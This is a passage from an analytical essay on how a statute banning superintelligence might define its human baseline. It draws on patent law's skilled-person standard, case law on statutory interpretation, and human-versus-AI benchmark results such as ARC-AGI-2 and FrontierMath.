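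Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses a longer reference period. Its February 2026 version has a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. An earlier version expressed this in effective training compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one year would be roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35).

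In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. The two can differ greatly, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments. A statute therefore has to specify both the baseline year and the quantity to be measured.

Forecasters also fix dates. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, published by Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the forecast measures time from the point when AI could automate 20% of cognitive labour, and weights each task by its share of economic output in 2020. Without a fixed date, the weights would change during the forecast, because automation makes some tasks cheaper and people move to new ones.

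### When a moving baseline measures speed

A moving baseline that includes AI-assisted humans can end up measuring how fast AI is improving rather than how capable it is. Suppose, as a simple model, that capability is a single number that doubles every D months. The strongest AI is inside a laboratory, and everyone else uses AI that is L months behind it. They copy that AI's answers, so they perform exactly as well as it does.

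Capability doubles L/D times in L months, so the strongest AI is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the people in the comparison. Suppose the lag is four months and the law bans any AI at least 1.5 times as capable as AI-assisted humans. The table sets the strongest AI's capability at 100 on the day the law takes effect and shows what would happen if development continued.

| | Capability doubles every 12 months | Capability doubles every 4 months |
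|---|---|---|
| Strongest AI on the first day | 100 | 100 |
| AI-assisted humans on the first day | 79 | 50 |
| Strongest AI after three years | 800 | 51,200 |
| AI-assisted humans after three years | 635 | 25,600 |
| Ratio throughout | 1.26 | 2 |
| Does the ban apply? | Never | From the first day |

With the slower doubling time, AI could become a thousand times as capable in ten years and remain lawful. With the faster one, the law bans AI with a capability of 100, which would be lawful with the slower one. The law bans AI if its capability doubles in less than about 6.8 months, whatever level it has reached.

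Keeping a system private for longer raises the ratio, as faster progress does. If capability doubles every 12 months but the developer keeps its best system private for eight months instead of four, the ratio rises to 1.59 and the ban applies.

The model is only an illustration. No single number measures capability across all tasks, and it is unclear what "1.5 times as capable" would mean for legal advice. Neither the lag nor the doubling time would stay constant for years. People may also improve on their AI's answers. If they always made its results 25% better, the two ratios would be 1.01 and 1.6, and the ban would still apply only in the second case. If their contribution shrank to nothing as AI improved, the first ratio would rise only to 1.26.

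A moving baseline of unaided humans mostly avoids this problem, because a machine that keeps improving will eventually cross any fixed margin above them.

Rapid progress gives courts, regulators and security teams less time to adapt, so one could defend the assisted version by arguing that speed is dangerous in itself. But a law can limit speed explicitly, by comparing progress with a stated period as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It shouldn't do so by accident, through a definition that appears to be about capability.

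### How courts date an undated word

If a statute refers to "human cognitive performance" without a date, a court has to decide which year's humans are the baseline. British and American courts would approach this differently but could well reach the same answer.

British courts generally treat a statute as "always speaking", meaning they apply its words to the world as it is when a case arises. In *R v Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords held that "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 could include psychiatric illness caused by silent telephone calls. In *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), it held that a 1990 Act on human embryos covered embryos made by a cloning technique that Parliament had not known about.

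*Owens v Owens* (2018) is a closer analogy for a human baseline. Under the divorce law then in force, courts had to decide whether one spouse had behaved in such a way that the other could not reasonably be expected to live with them. The Supreme Court explained that the test stayed the same while its application changed with social norms. A court could treat "human cognitive performance" in the same way and compare the machine with the humans of the day.

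The doctrine has limits. In *News Corp UK & Ireland v HMRC* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to extend a tax exemption for newspapers to their digital editions, partly because EU law had stopped Britain from widening such exemptions. A prosecutor could argue that a similar limit applies to a ban on superintelligence, since Parliament is unlikely to have wanted the legal threshold to rise each time AI made people more capable. The developer would answer that Parliament could have tied "human" to a particular year but chose not to.

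American courts start with what a statute's words meant when Congress enacted them. *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019) concerned a 1925 arbitration law that exempts certain transport workers' "contracts of employment". Today the phrase suggests employees, but in 1925 it also covered independent contractors, so the Supreme Court held that a court could not force a truck driver working as a contractor into arbitration.

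This rule fixes only the meaning of the words at the year of enactment. The facts they describe can still change, so the rule does not fix the human baseline at that year. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a 1937 tax on "money remuneration" did not cover stock options, but added that new applications of a statute may arise as the world changes. "Money" still means a medium of exchange, and electronic pay transfers now qualify even if they were uncommon in 1937.

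The phrase "the fastest human" meant the same thing in 1912 as it does now, but it referred to a different person. If "human cognitive performance" means what humans can do, its meaning can stay fixed while the level an AI must exceed changes. To establish a fixed-date baseline, the prosecution would have to show that Congress meant the particular level people had reached when it passed the law.

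*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), decided six weeks after *New Prime*, gives the developer more support. A 1945 law grants international organisations the same immunity from lawsuits "as is enjoyed by foreign governments". Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but American law later narrowed it. The Supreme Court held that the organisations had only the narrower, present-day immunity, which meant that the comparison moved as the law changed. The Court relied partly on a rule about statutes that refer to other law, so the case does not settle how to read a statute that refers to human ability.

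A developer could go further and argue that a mathematician using AI is a new case of human performance, just as an electronic transfer is a new case of money. The prosecution would reply that ordinary speakers in 2026 distinguished between what a person can do and what AI can do for her. If the developer won both arguments, the baseline would be moving and AI-assisted, and such a baseline can measure speed instead of capability.

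The rule of lenity resolves serious doubts in the defendant's favour, so it would support whichever reading gave the higher baseline. Developers would want a moving baseline if human performance had improved and a fixed one if it had declined. They couldn't have both, because the Supreme Court refused in *Clark v. Martinez* (2005) to give the same statutory words different meanings in different cases. The first developer to win on this point might therefore leave later developers with a baseline that is worse for them.

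### Old humans and new tasks

A legislature can avoid this litigation by naming a year, but in 2036 nobody can test people as they were in 2026. Some will have died, and the rest will have learned and forgotten things. Courts sometimes reconstruct past knowledge from documents, as in patent cases, which look back to the filing date. Documents are much less useful for showing how many problems an expert would have solved in an hour.

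Climate law can use a fixed date because governments have records. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 measures cuts in carbon dioxide against 1990 emissions, so nobody has to recreate that year's economy. OpenAI's 2024 baseline for its researchers is less reliable. Help Net Security reports that the company began tracking experiments per researcher in January 2025, so this measure can't show how much they have improved since 2024, though OpenAI may have other records of their work.

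The obvious way to fix the baseline at a date is to test people in that year and keep the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does something similar with AI scores in a template for company safety policies. The template lists scores on standard tests, set below what the best AI achieved in early 2024, and a model stays below the threshold only if it scores under all of them. A regulator could store human scores in the same way.

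Stored scores apply only to the questions that people answered. If those questions leak into a model's training data, the model may reproduce memorized answers and seem more capable than it is. The regulator therefore has to keep the questions secret and eventually replace them.

A regulator can link a new test to an old one by giving both to the same people. Suppose the experts of 2026 averaged 60 on the original test. In 2032 the regulator gives new experts that test and a harder replacement, and finds that those who score 60 on the original typically score 45 on the replacement. The 2026 baseline then becomes 45 on the new test. This works only if both tests measure the same skills, and each new link adds some error.

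American courts have already faced this problem with IQ tests. Publishers set the average score at 100 for a sample of people tested at a particular time. Average performance in the United States rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so a person tends to score higher against an old sample than against a recent one.

The date of an IQ test's comparison sample can decide whether a prisoner is executed. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court prohibited the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. States often look for an IQ of about 70 or below as evidence of such a disability. A prisoner who scores 74 against a sample tested 20 years ago might score 68 against a current one, and courts have disagreed about whether to correct for the difference. A superintelligence law could prevent a similar dispute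 by specifying the reference year and the method for updating the test.

Stored results don't cover tasks that didn't exist in the reference year. A 1990 baseline, for example, would have no human scores for finding a flaw in a smartphone app. If the law leaves out new tasks, the test will cover a shrinking share of what people do. In 1800 about three-quarters of the American workforce worked on farms, compared with less than 2% now. A test limited to the tasks of 1800 would show that machines have taken over much of the economy, even though most adults still have jobs.

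The Climate Change Act allows different base years for different gases, which suggests a partial answer. Its base year for hydrofluorocarbons, which are used mainly in cooling equipment, is 1995. A ban on superintelligence could likewise give each new task its own base year, the first in which enough people do the task well enough to test. The law would then take in later improvements through the new tasks, but only once for each task.

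A better option for many tasks is to fix the date of the tools, as OpenAI's weapons threshold does, and test present-day people. In 2036 a regulator could recruit experts, limit them to tools available in 2026, and test them on both old and new tasks. Experts' own abilities would still change over time, but new AI releases would no longer raise the baseline.

### A threshold that can only fall

A legislature could also let the baseline move only downward. The regulator would test people every year and set the legal threshold at the lowest result to date. If people got worse at a task, the threshold would fall, but it would not rise again when they improved.

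Suppose the law bans any machine that scores higher than a panel of experts.

| Year | Panel's score, and moving threshold | Fixed threshold | One-way threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 78 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 66 | 70 | 66 |
| 4 | 73 | 70 | 66 |

A machine that scores 72 is illegal every year under the fixed and one-way thresholds. Under the moving threshold, it is illegal in years 1 and 3 and legal in years 2 and 4. A machine that scores 68 is always legal under the fixed threshold, but it is illegal from year 3 onwards under the one-way threshold.

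The one-way rule keeps the main advantage of each approach. Better AI tools can't raise the threshold, but it falls if people become less able to check a machine's work. The rule also suits anyone who thinks a threshold set too high would be harder to correct than one set too low.

Under a similar rule in American energy law, the Department of Energy may tighten efficiency standards for household appliances but not weaken them. In 2001 it published a stricter standard for central air conditioners, and the next year it tried to replace this with a weaker one. A federal appeals court blocked the change in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004).

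Human test scores vary by chance, so if the threshold could fall with them but never rise, an unusually low result would lower it permanently. Suppose experts' true ability stays at 70, but each year's result has a standard error of two points. After ten annual tests, the lowest result would typically be about 67, and the threshold would have fallen to that level although the experts had not got worse. The regulator could reduce this effect by testing more people, or by lowering the threshold only after two consecutive declines too large to be likely by chance.

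Experts who deliberately did badly in a single year would also lower the threshold permanently. Requiring a second panel to confirm any decline would make this harder.

A falling threshold also creates a problem of notice, because a system that was lawful in December could become illegal in January without changing. The law could apply a lower threshold only to training that begins after the regulator publishes it, and give developers several months to restrict or shut down existing systems. That would be fairer to developers, but it would leave some systems running after people had become less able to supervise them.

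The rule would bind the regulator but not the legislature, so lawmakers could still raise the threshold by amending the statute if people became much better at supervising AI. Developers who wanted a higher limit would then have to argue for it in public, whereas at present they might get one by releasing a better model.

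## Patent law's skilled person as a precedent

Patent law has compared inventions with the abilities of an imaginary human since the middle of the nineteenth century. A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years. This monopoly is costly to everyone else, so the law withholds it from improvements that ordinary workers in the field would have made anyway. The imaginary human, called the person skilled in the art, represents those workers. ("Art" is an old word for a field of technology.)

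Section 103 of the US Patent Act forbids a patent on anything that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". Article 56 of the European Patent Convention contains a similar rule, and Abbott notes in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), a law review article on AI and patents, that nearly every country has one.

### Doorknobs, ploughs and pedals

In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, because the change took no more skill than an ordinary mechanic had. In *Cuno v. Automatic Devices* (1941), the Court set a stricter standard, requiring an invention to show a "flash of creative genius", which lawyers took to exclude ideas that came from long experiment. Judges had no good way to find out how an inventor had arrived at an idea. In 1952 Congress adopted the obviousness test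 instead, and added that how somebody made an invention doesn't count against it. A ban on superintelligence that compared results on named tasks would likewise disregard how a system produced them.

*Graham v. John Deere* (1966) set out the steps that American courts still follow. A court first establishes the prior art, meaning what the public already knew. It then identifies how the invention differs from the prior art and decides how much skill an ordinary worker in the field has. Finally, it judges whether such a worker would have found the differences obvious. The court can also consider other evidence, such as the invention's commercial success or others' years of failed attempts to solve the same problem.

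The case concerned a clamp that lets the shank of a plough, the bar that carries the blade, spring upwards when it hits a rock. Graham already had a patent on a similar clamp. In the new version he moved the shank from above a hinged plate to below it, and he argued that this let the shank flex along its whole length. The court found that a person of ordinary skill who wanted more flex would have seen immediately that they should swap the two parts, so the patent was invalid.

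*KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) concerned an engineer named Engelgau's patent on an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot. An older patent, Asano's, already described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and other patents described sensors and explained that their wires wore out if the sensor moved. The appeals court refused to combine these patents, partly because Asano had been trying to solve a different problem. The Supreme Court thought this underestimated the skilled person, whom it described as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", able to fit earlier patents together like the pieces of a puzzle.

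The courts in *KSR* agreed on who the skilled person was but disagreed on whether the design would have been obvious to that person. The trial judge had specified a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, and familiarity with pedal controls, and neither side seriously disputed this. He found the design obvious, the appeals court reversed him, and the Supreme Court sided with him. So even a statute that specifies the human in the comparison leaves room to argue about what that human can do. A ban can narrow the argument by relying on tests of real people, which patent courts hardly ever use.

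### An ordinary worker who has read everything

American courts have held that the skilled person is an ordinary member of the field, neither an amateur nor a genius. In terms of the ordinary-human baseline, this is the median skilled adult rather than the median adult. The level of skill depends on the field, so the skilled person may have little education if the invention is a device that keeps flies away from horses, but may have a doctorate if it is a new drug.

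The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, lists five factors for setting the level of skill: the type of problems in the field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology and the education of people who work in the field. An earlier list also included the inventor's own education, until the court objected that real inventors range from "ignorant geniuses to Nobel laureates". But Meara (2002), in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art?*, still counted six factors, and a treatise chapter, *Chapter §9.05 Graham Factor (3)*, includes the inventor's education among the evidence that courts and juries consider.

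Meara complained that the court had given remarkably little guidance on the skilled person. NAPP, an American association of patent practitioners, reports that some patent examiners, when challenged to state the level of skill, simply point to earlier inventions, which don't show what degree or experience a worker would have.

When courts do set a level of skill, they often have to choose between experts called by opposing sides. Abbott describes *Mobil Oil v. Amoco*, a dispute over petroleum-refining catalysts. Mobil, which owned the patents, called an expert who thought the skilled person had a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience. Amoco, which wanted the patents struck down, called one who thought the person had a doctorate and several years' experience. The judge chose a master's degree and two or three years' experience. The trial lasted three weeks and produced more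 than 3,300 pages of transcript, though the level of skill was only one of the issues.

A regulator could use a description like the judge's to decide whom to recruit for a human baseline, but would still not know how well those people perform. Two chemists with the same degree and experience can differ enormously in how well they perform. Patent law relies on an expert witness's opinion of what the skilled person could do, but a regulator could use test scores.

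The law presumes that the skilled person knows everything public in the field, and everything from other fields that bears on the problem. One court pictured the inventor in a workshop with all the relevant documents hanging on the walls. Judge Learned Hand called the skilled person a "mythically omniscient worker". No real inventor could know so much, but the presumption stops people from patenting something the public already has.

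A ban that adopted patent law's skilled person unchanged would therefore compare the machine with someone of average ability who knows more than any real person could. The doctors in Microsoft's diagnosis study, by contrast, had no books or search engines, so neither baseline resembles a doctor at work. If the legislature wants to use ordinary professionals as the baseline, it should keep patent law's level of skill, drop the unrealistic knowledge, and give people reference materials and a stated amount of time.

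### Teams, tools and filing dates

The skilled person can be a team in fields where people work in teams. The European Patent Office's guidelines describe the skilled person as someone of average knowledge and ability, but say that a research or production team may sometimes be more appropriate. A superintelligence law based on this approach would use a group baseline only for work that groups do, so it could compare a machine with one translator for translation and with a team of designers for aircraft design.

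*Schlumberger v Electromagnetic Geoservices* (2010), an English case, shows how much can depend on who is in the imaginary team. The patent covered using electromagnetic surveys to find out whether a layer of rock under the seabed holds oil or gas. Academic specialists already used such surveys to study the sea floor, while oil companies mostly relied on sound waves. The trial judge put both an oil geophysicist and an electromagnetic specialist in the team, and found the invention obvious. The Court of Appeal upheld the patent, reasoning that the team should reflect real research teams of the time, and that a court can't assume two kinds of expert were already working together if the clever step was to bring them together.

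A ban with a group baseline could include this rule, so that a developer couldn't insist on comparing its machine with a combination of specialists that no firm employs.

The European guidelines also assume the skilled person has the normal means for routine work and experiments in the field. A chemist, for instance, has a laboratory and ordinary software, but not an experimental instrument that only one university owns. The permitted tools are whatever people in the field normally use, rather than a fixed list or the best tools available.

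Applied to superintelligence, that rule would produce an AI-assisted baseline in any profession where people routinely use AI. This could raise the problem of the expert who copies the answers of the machine under test. Patent law avoids the equivalent problem by setting a date for the comparison. Section 103 now refers to what would have been obvious before the application's "effective filing date", and for older patents the relevant date is that of the invention. A new machine tool can't make itself obvious by becoming one of the skilled person's routine tools, because the comparison date falls before the public has it.

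A ban could do the same by dating each comparison to the start of the system's training. The experts could use any AI in routine use on that day, which would always exclude the system under test. The developer would also know the baseline before spending money on the training run. If a regulator published human scores every January and a company started training a model in March 2027, the January 2027 scores would apply to that model permanently, even if a trial took place in 2030.

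Because the standard is applied as of each application's date, it can change from one case to the next but stays fixed within each case. The Court in *Graham* insisted that its standard had never changed, though technology had advanced quickly and inventors had to keep up with it. It made a similar point at the end of *KSR*, observing that today's advances become the starting point for tomorrow's. If a ban set a date for each system, its standard would also change from one system to the next. A developer could then still advance in small steps unless the legislature also adopted the one-way rule, under which the threshold can only fall.

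European examiners consider whether the skilled person would have arrived at the invention, not merely whether they could have. The same distinction matters when drafting a definition of superintelligence. The expert who scored 72 with a tool that scored 80 could have copied its answers, but she didn't. A statute would credit her with 80 if it refers to what people "can" do, and with 72 if it refers to how they perform.

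Patent law is least helpful on how far a system must exceed the human baseline, and it gives drafters no number to use. *Hotchkiss* required more skill than an ordinary mechanic's, so an invention that only matches ordinary skill fails. But courts have never fixed how much more is enough, and Abbott quotes a complaint that they give almost no guidance on the degree of ingenuity required.

### Abbott's inventive machine

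Abbott argues that as machines begin to invent, the skilled person standard has to reflect how people in a field really work. If the average researcher can produce inventions by asking a computer for them, but courts still imagine a researcher without the computer, routine results will seem ingenious and companies will be able to patent thousands of them. He describes this change in five phases.

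| Phase | Who invents | Who the skilled person should be | When, as of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Humans | A person | Past |
| II | Humans, with specialised AI behind them | A person assisted by technology | Present |
| III | Humans and specialised AI, in competition | An assisted person or a specialised AI | Short term |
| IV | Specialised AI and AGI, both ahead of humans | An AGI assisted by specialised AI | Medium term |
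| V | Superintelligence | A superintelligence | Long term |

Abbott dates the end of Phase I to 1998 or earlier, when the US Patent Office granted a patent on an invention devised by a neural network called the Creativity Machine. He expected Phase IV to begin with AGI, perhaps 25 years after he wrote.

For Phase II, Abbott proposes the modest change of adding a sixth factor for determining the level of skill, "technologies used by active workers". Once inventive machines are the standard way to do research in a field, he proposes a larger change, which is to make the skilled person an inventive machine. He concedes that it would be simpler to imagine a person using such a machine, with the same outcome, but he prefers the machine because it would be doing the inventing.

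He reworks the Mobil case to illustrate this. In the first version, a chemist with a master's degree has a computer with information on every catalyst used in any industry, which can also test variations on a design. If the patented catalyst is a minor variation on one used in ammonia production, it may well be obvious to that chemist, though it might not have been to a chemist without the computer. In the second version, set ten years later, researchers tell a machine what properties they want and it designs the catalyst. A court would have to establish how widely researchers use such machines, choose one to represent the average worker, and decide whether the invention would have been obvious to it.

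The choice of machine affects the result. Suppose one AI system has 35% of the market for catalyst research and another has 20%. Fewer inventions qualify if a patent fails whenever either system would find the invention obvious than if it fails only when both would. Abbott prefers the second rule because it rewards a company whose machine outperforms a competitor's. A ban that allowed experts "the usual AI tools" would need a similar rule, because an expert who can choose the better tool for each task sets a higher baseline than one who has to use the market leader.

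To make the test more objective, Abbott suggests checking whether the standard machine can reproduce the invention. A court might give the machine all the public information and a day to work. The time limit is necessary because a machine that produces semi-random designs might eventually reproduce almost any invention.

A regulator could reverse this test by having people try to reproduce what the machine did. It would give a panel of experts the same problem and a fixed time, without showing them the machine's solution, which would look easy in hindsight. This would be especially useful for new tasks, where no stored human scores exist. The regulator would have to choose the problems before seeing the machine's results. Otherwise, a developer could make people look better than they are by submitting problems its machine had failed, and a prosecutor could make them look worse by picking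 only the machine's successes.

The article takes its title from Abbott's last phase, in which everything is obvious to a sufficiently intelligent machine. If that machine is the skilled person, nobody can get a patent under the present rules. This does not worry him much, because invention needs less incentive when machines do it routinely, and governments could still reward costly work such as drug trials in other ways, for instance with a period of exclusive sales.

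The same step would make a ban on superintelligence meaningless. If the law compared each new system with the standard worker in its field, and that worker was by then a superintelligence, a new superintelligence would count as average. Patent law can let a machine replace the human in the comparison because it is meant to identify what is exceptional, but a ban is supposed to identify what is beyond people, so its baseline has to remain human no matter how people's work changes.

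### Doubts about changing the skilled person

Abbott's proposal might change little in practice. He cites Rebecca Eisenberg, a patent scholar, who found in 2004 that few cases involve explicit findings about the level of skill. If judges decide whether an invention seems obvious without thinking much about the imaginary person's skill, replacing that person with a machine may not affect their decisions. Someone could agree that patents should become harder to get as AI makes inventing cheaper, but still think that courts should look directly at how much an invention cost and how likely it was to succeed. Abbott is sympathetic to this view, and suggests that courts rely more on economic evidence once machines do most research.

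The objection doesn't apply to a ban that uses test scores, because a regulator must decide which people to compare a machine with before finding that it outscored them. In a patent case, though, a judge can find a pedal obvious without deciding whether the skilled person has a degree.

Abbott also acknowledges that his test might be harder to apply than the current one. Judges already struggle to imagine what another person would find obvious, and a machine may be good at things people find hard and bad at things a toddler can do.

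Other scholars doubt that AI calls for much legal change. Burk (2021) quotes the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who holds that legal problems caused by new technology are "relatively rare and quite specific". Abbott's sixth factor would fit that view better than his inventive machine would, since courts have dealt with microscopes and computers by assuming that the skilled person has them.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has repeatedly asked the public how AI affects the skilled person test. Its request for comments in the Federal Register (2024) summarises the replies to earlier rounds. In reply to a 2019 request, some respondents argued that AI could not affect a test about a "person" because AI isn't one. Others thought the existing factors for assessing skill were enough, because the level of skill has always risen when new tools spread. Many expected AI to raise that level, but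 some warned the office not to assume that AI was already in common use in every field.

Comments in 2023 disagreed more widely. Some organisations wanted the office to treat whatever AI contributed to an invention as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant could prove otherwise. Others argued that using AI should not make an invention more likely to be obvious. The first approach would give inventors good reason to conceal their use of AI, while the second could let a company patent something that any competitor's software would have produced in an afternoon.

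The 2024 request contained 15 questions, several of which would also be useful to someone drafting a superintelligence ban. The office asked whether the "person" in section 103 has to be human. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human can be an inventor, but it relied on the word "individual", which section 103 does not use for the skilled person. The office also asked how it could determine which AI tools are in common use, and whether it should presume that the skilled person uses them.

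Another question concerned the age of an AI model's information. If an examiner asks a current chatbot whether a 2021 invention was obvious, the chatbot may have been trained on the patent. This is another reason for a superintelligence regulator to preserve old versions of any AI tools that people may use in its tests.

The responses included Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024), whose letterhead lists people from IBM, Pfizer and Amgen (PHOSITA is the American abbreviation for the skilled person). Companies like these own patents and also attack their competitors' patents, so a higher level of skill would take away some of their monopolies and free them from some of their competitors'. The office also held a public listening session, which it announced in USPTO's *Impact of the Proliferation of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA*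 (2024).

In November 2025 the office issued revised guidance on who counts as the inventor when somebody uses AI. The guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or software. It does not set the skilled person's level, but if AI is a tool like any other, it is hard to see why the skilled person should have to work without it once everyone in the field uses it.

A board of appeal at the European Patent Office was more cautious in T 1193/23, a 2025 decision. One side had offered a ChatGPT answer as evidence of what a patent term meant. The board replied that the popularity of chatbots does not show that their answers match a skilled person's understanding at the relevant date, because the answers depend on unknown training data and on how the user words the question. The board was interpreting a patent, not deciding whether an invention was obvious, but the same doubts would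 apply if a court consulted Abbott's standard machine about obviousness.

### The same improvement, opposite effects

Patent law can tolerate a standard that rises with technology because a higher standard makes patents harder to get. But in a ban on superintelligence, a higher human baseline makes the law easier for developers to satisfy. Suppose a single scale measures both the difficulty of an invention and the capability of a machine, and better AI tools raise an ordinary chemist from 40 to 60 on it.

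| | Chemist at 40 | Chemist at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| An invention of difficulty 50 | Not obvious, so the inventor can patent it | Obvious, so nobody can |
| A machine with a score of 50, under a ban on machines that exceed the chemist | Illegal | Lawful |

When routine tools make the skilled chemist more capable, inventors find it harder to get patents, which restrains monopolies. If a drafter copied the skilled person into a ban on superintelligence, including the rule on routine tools, the same improvement would benefit AI developers. The human baseline would rise as tools improved, and AI systems the ban once covered would gradually fall outside it.

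The parties' arguments would be reversed too. In the *Mobil* case, the patent owner wanted a less qualified chemist and its challenger wanted a more qualified one. A developer accused of building a superintelligence would want the chemist with the doctorate, the best software and several colleagues, while the prosecution would want the one with the bachelor's degree.

The two laws would also give companies opposite incentives to disclose the use of AI. Abbott wants patent applicants to disclose when a machine has done an inventor's work, so that the Patent Office can tell when machines have become standard in a field. An applicant who expects to file more patents has a reason not to disclose this, since every disclosure helps make later patents harder to get. An AI developer under a ban would be eager to report how widely people used its products and how much the products improved their performance,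 because this would raise the limit on its next system. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of such reports than a patent office needs to be.

Mistakes also have different consequences in patent law and in a ban. If the skilled person is defined as too capable, some inventors are denied patents they deserved and may invest less in future, but the public still gets the inventions they disclosed. If a ban sets the human baseline too high, it allows a machine that the legislature meant to prohibit.

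### Waiting for an answer

A patent owner can wait years to find out whether a patent is valid. Graham received his in 1953. One appeals court upheld it in 1955, another rejected it in 1964, and the Supreme Court settled the question in 1966. Engelgau's patent dates from 2001, and the final decision came in 2007. In each case, lawyers and experts had to reconstruct years later what the imaginary skilled person would have thought.

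Thomas Jefferson sat on the board that granted the first American patents. In an 1813 letter quoted in *Graham*, he explained that the board had been too busy to develop proper rules. The task had passed to the courts, which he hoped would create a system under which "every one might know when his actions were safe and lawful". The Supreme Court did not state the rule about the ordinary mechanic until 1851, and Congress did not put a version of it in a statute until 1952.

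Such delay is bearable when only money is at stake, and American law has no criminal penalty for infringing a patent. A developer who could go to prison needs to know before training a system whether it will be legal. A test that a court can apply only afterwards, with experts who disagree about an imaginary person, is also open to a challenge for vagueness.

The contrast isn't absolute, because criminal law does sometimes judge people afterwards against an imaginary person. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), an antitrust case, Justice Holmes observed that a man's fate often depends on whether he estimates some matter of degree the same way a jury later does. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), jurors in obscenity trials apply the standards of an average person in the community. Abbott criticizes the obviousness test by comparing it to Justice Stewart's remark in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964)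 that he knew obscenity when he saw it. Stewart was voting to overturn a cinema manager's conviction.

A cinema manager has some idea of what shocks his neighbours, and a driver knows roughly how other people drive, but an AI developer has no comparable sense of what an average chemist could do with a laboratory, routine software and perfect knowledge of the literature. The developer could find out by testing chemists, but then the law might as well use the test results instead of the imaginary chemist.

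A ban could more usefully copy the patent office than the patent courts, because an examiner applies the test without waiting for a lawsuit. The USPTO's manual requires examiners who reject an application as obvious to explain why the invention would have been obvious at the relevant time. The Court in *Graham* gave the office the main responsibility for weeding out bad applications, although the office was receiving almost 100,000 a year and had a backlog of more than 200,000. A superintelligence regulator would have far fewer cases, since few companies can afford to train the most capable systems.

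Under such a scheme, a developer would submit its plans and its existing models' test scores before a large training run. If the regulator decided that the new model was likely to stay below the human baseline, the developer would be protected from prosecution for that run. Since nobody can predict a model's abilities exactly, the regulator could require the developer to pause at set points and test the model. If the model was approaching the baseline, the regulator could withdraw permission for the rest of the run without accusing anyone of a crime.

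Engelgau's patent application did not mention Asano's pedal, so the examiner approved his design without seeing the closest earlier one. Courts normally presume that a patent is valid because the patent office has examined it, but the Supreme Court remarked that this reason seemed much weaker here. A developer's protection should likewise depend on whether it gave the regulator all its test results, including any that showed the system doing better than people.

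## The same AI results measured against different human baselines

The earlier example of four successive releases used invented scores, but some real tests have measured people in more than one way. On tests of puzzles, mathematics and forecasting, an AI result that beats one human baseline often loses to another, but in persuasion the AI beat every kind of person the researchers recruited.

### Puzzles for ordinary people

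ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated rule changes them, and the test-taker has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who worked alone at computers in a conference room.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, puts the average test-taker at 60%, and OpenAI reports 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra is far ahead if the baseline is the average person. But every puzzle in the final test was solved by at least two people. If the baseline is the whole group of test-takers, with credit for any member's correct answer, the group scores 100% and Astra is behind.

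The group's perfect score was guaranteed, because Chollet and colleagues dropped every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. No machine can exceed a perfect score, so if a law covered only machines that exceed the group, this test could never show that a machine was covered.

Even the average human score depends on which puzzles are counted and how the results are aggregated. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the grids they attempted across all the candidate puzzles. For the puzzles the researchers kept, the figure was 66%, or 75% when they aggregated the results by puzzle. A machine that scored 70% would be above the first two averages but below the third.

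Without a scoring rule, the word "ordinary" does not set a clear baseline, as results on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the puzzles, show. Two people scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles, and together they solved all of them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on a similar set. Chollet and colleagues describe this as passing the "nominal human baseline", although o3 scored about ten points lower than either person.

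*H-ARC* (2024) gave the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to people recruited online. About ten people attempted each puzzle, with three tries each, and at least one person solved it in 98.8% of cases. Scored as a group that gets credit when any member succeeds, they did about as well as the two strong individuals. A legislature that chose ordinary people as its baseline and scored them this way would accidentally set roughly a best-human baseline.

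### Mathematicians in teams

In 2025 Epoch AI invited around forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts to a competition at MIT. It divided them into eight teams and gave them 23 problems like those in FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares the teams with o4-mini-medium, then the leading AI system on the test.

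| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium | 5 | 22% |
| Strongest result by a single team | 6 | 26% |
| Solved by at least one team | 8 | 35% |

The machine beat the average team but solved one fewer problem than the best team. With only 23 problems, luck could easily explain that difference.

Epoch AI thought 19% probably understated what a well-chosen team could do, because none of the eight teams had an expert in all four advanced fields. It thought 35% was too generous, because that figure allowed people eight attempts at each problem and the machine only one. The competition also had a different mix of difficulty from the full FrontierMath test. Adjusting for that raised the two human figures to about 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment would have given o4-mini-medium about 37%, when it actually scored 19% on the full test,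 so Epoch AI doubted the method.

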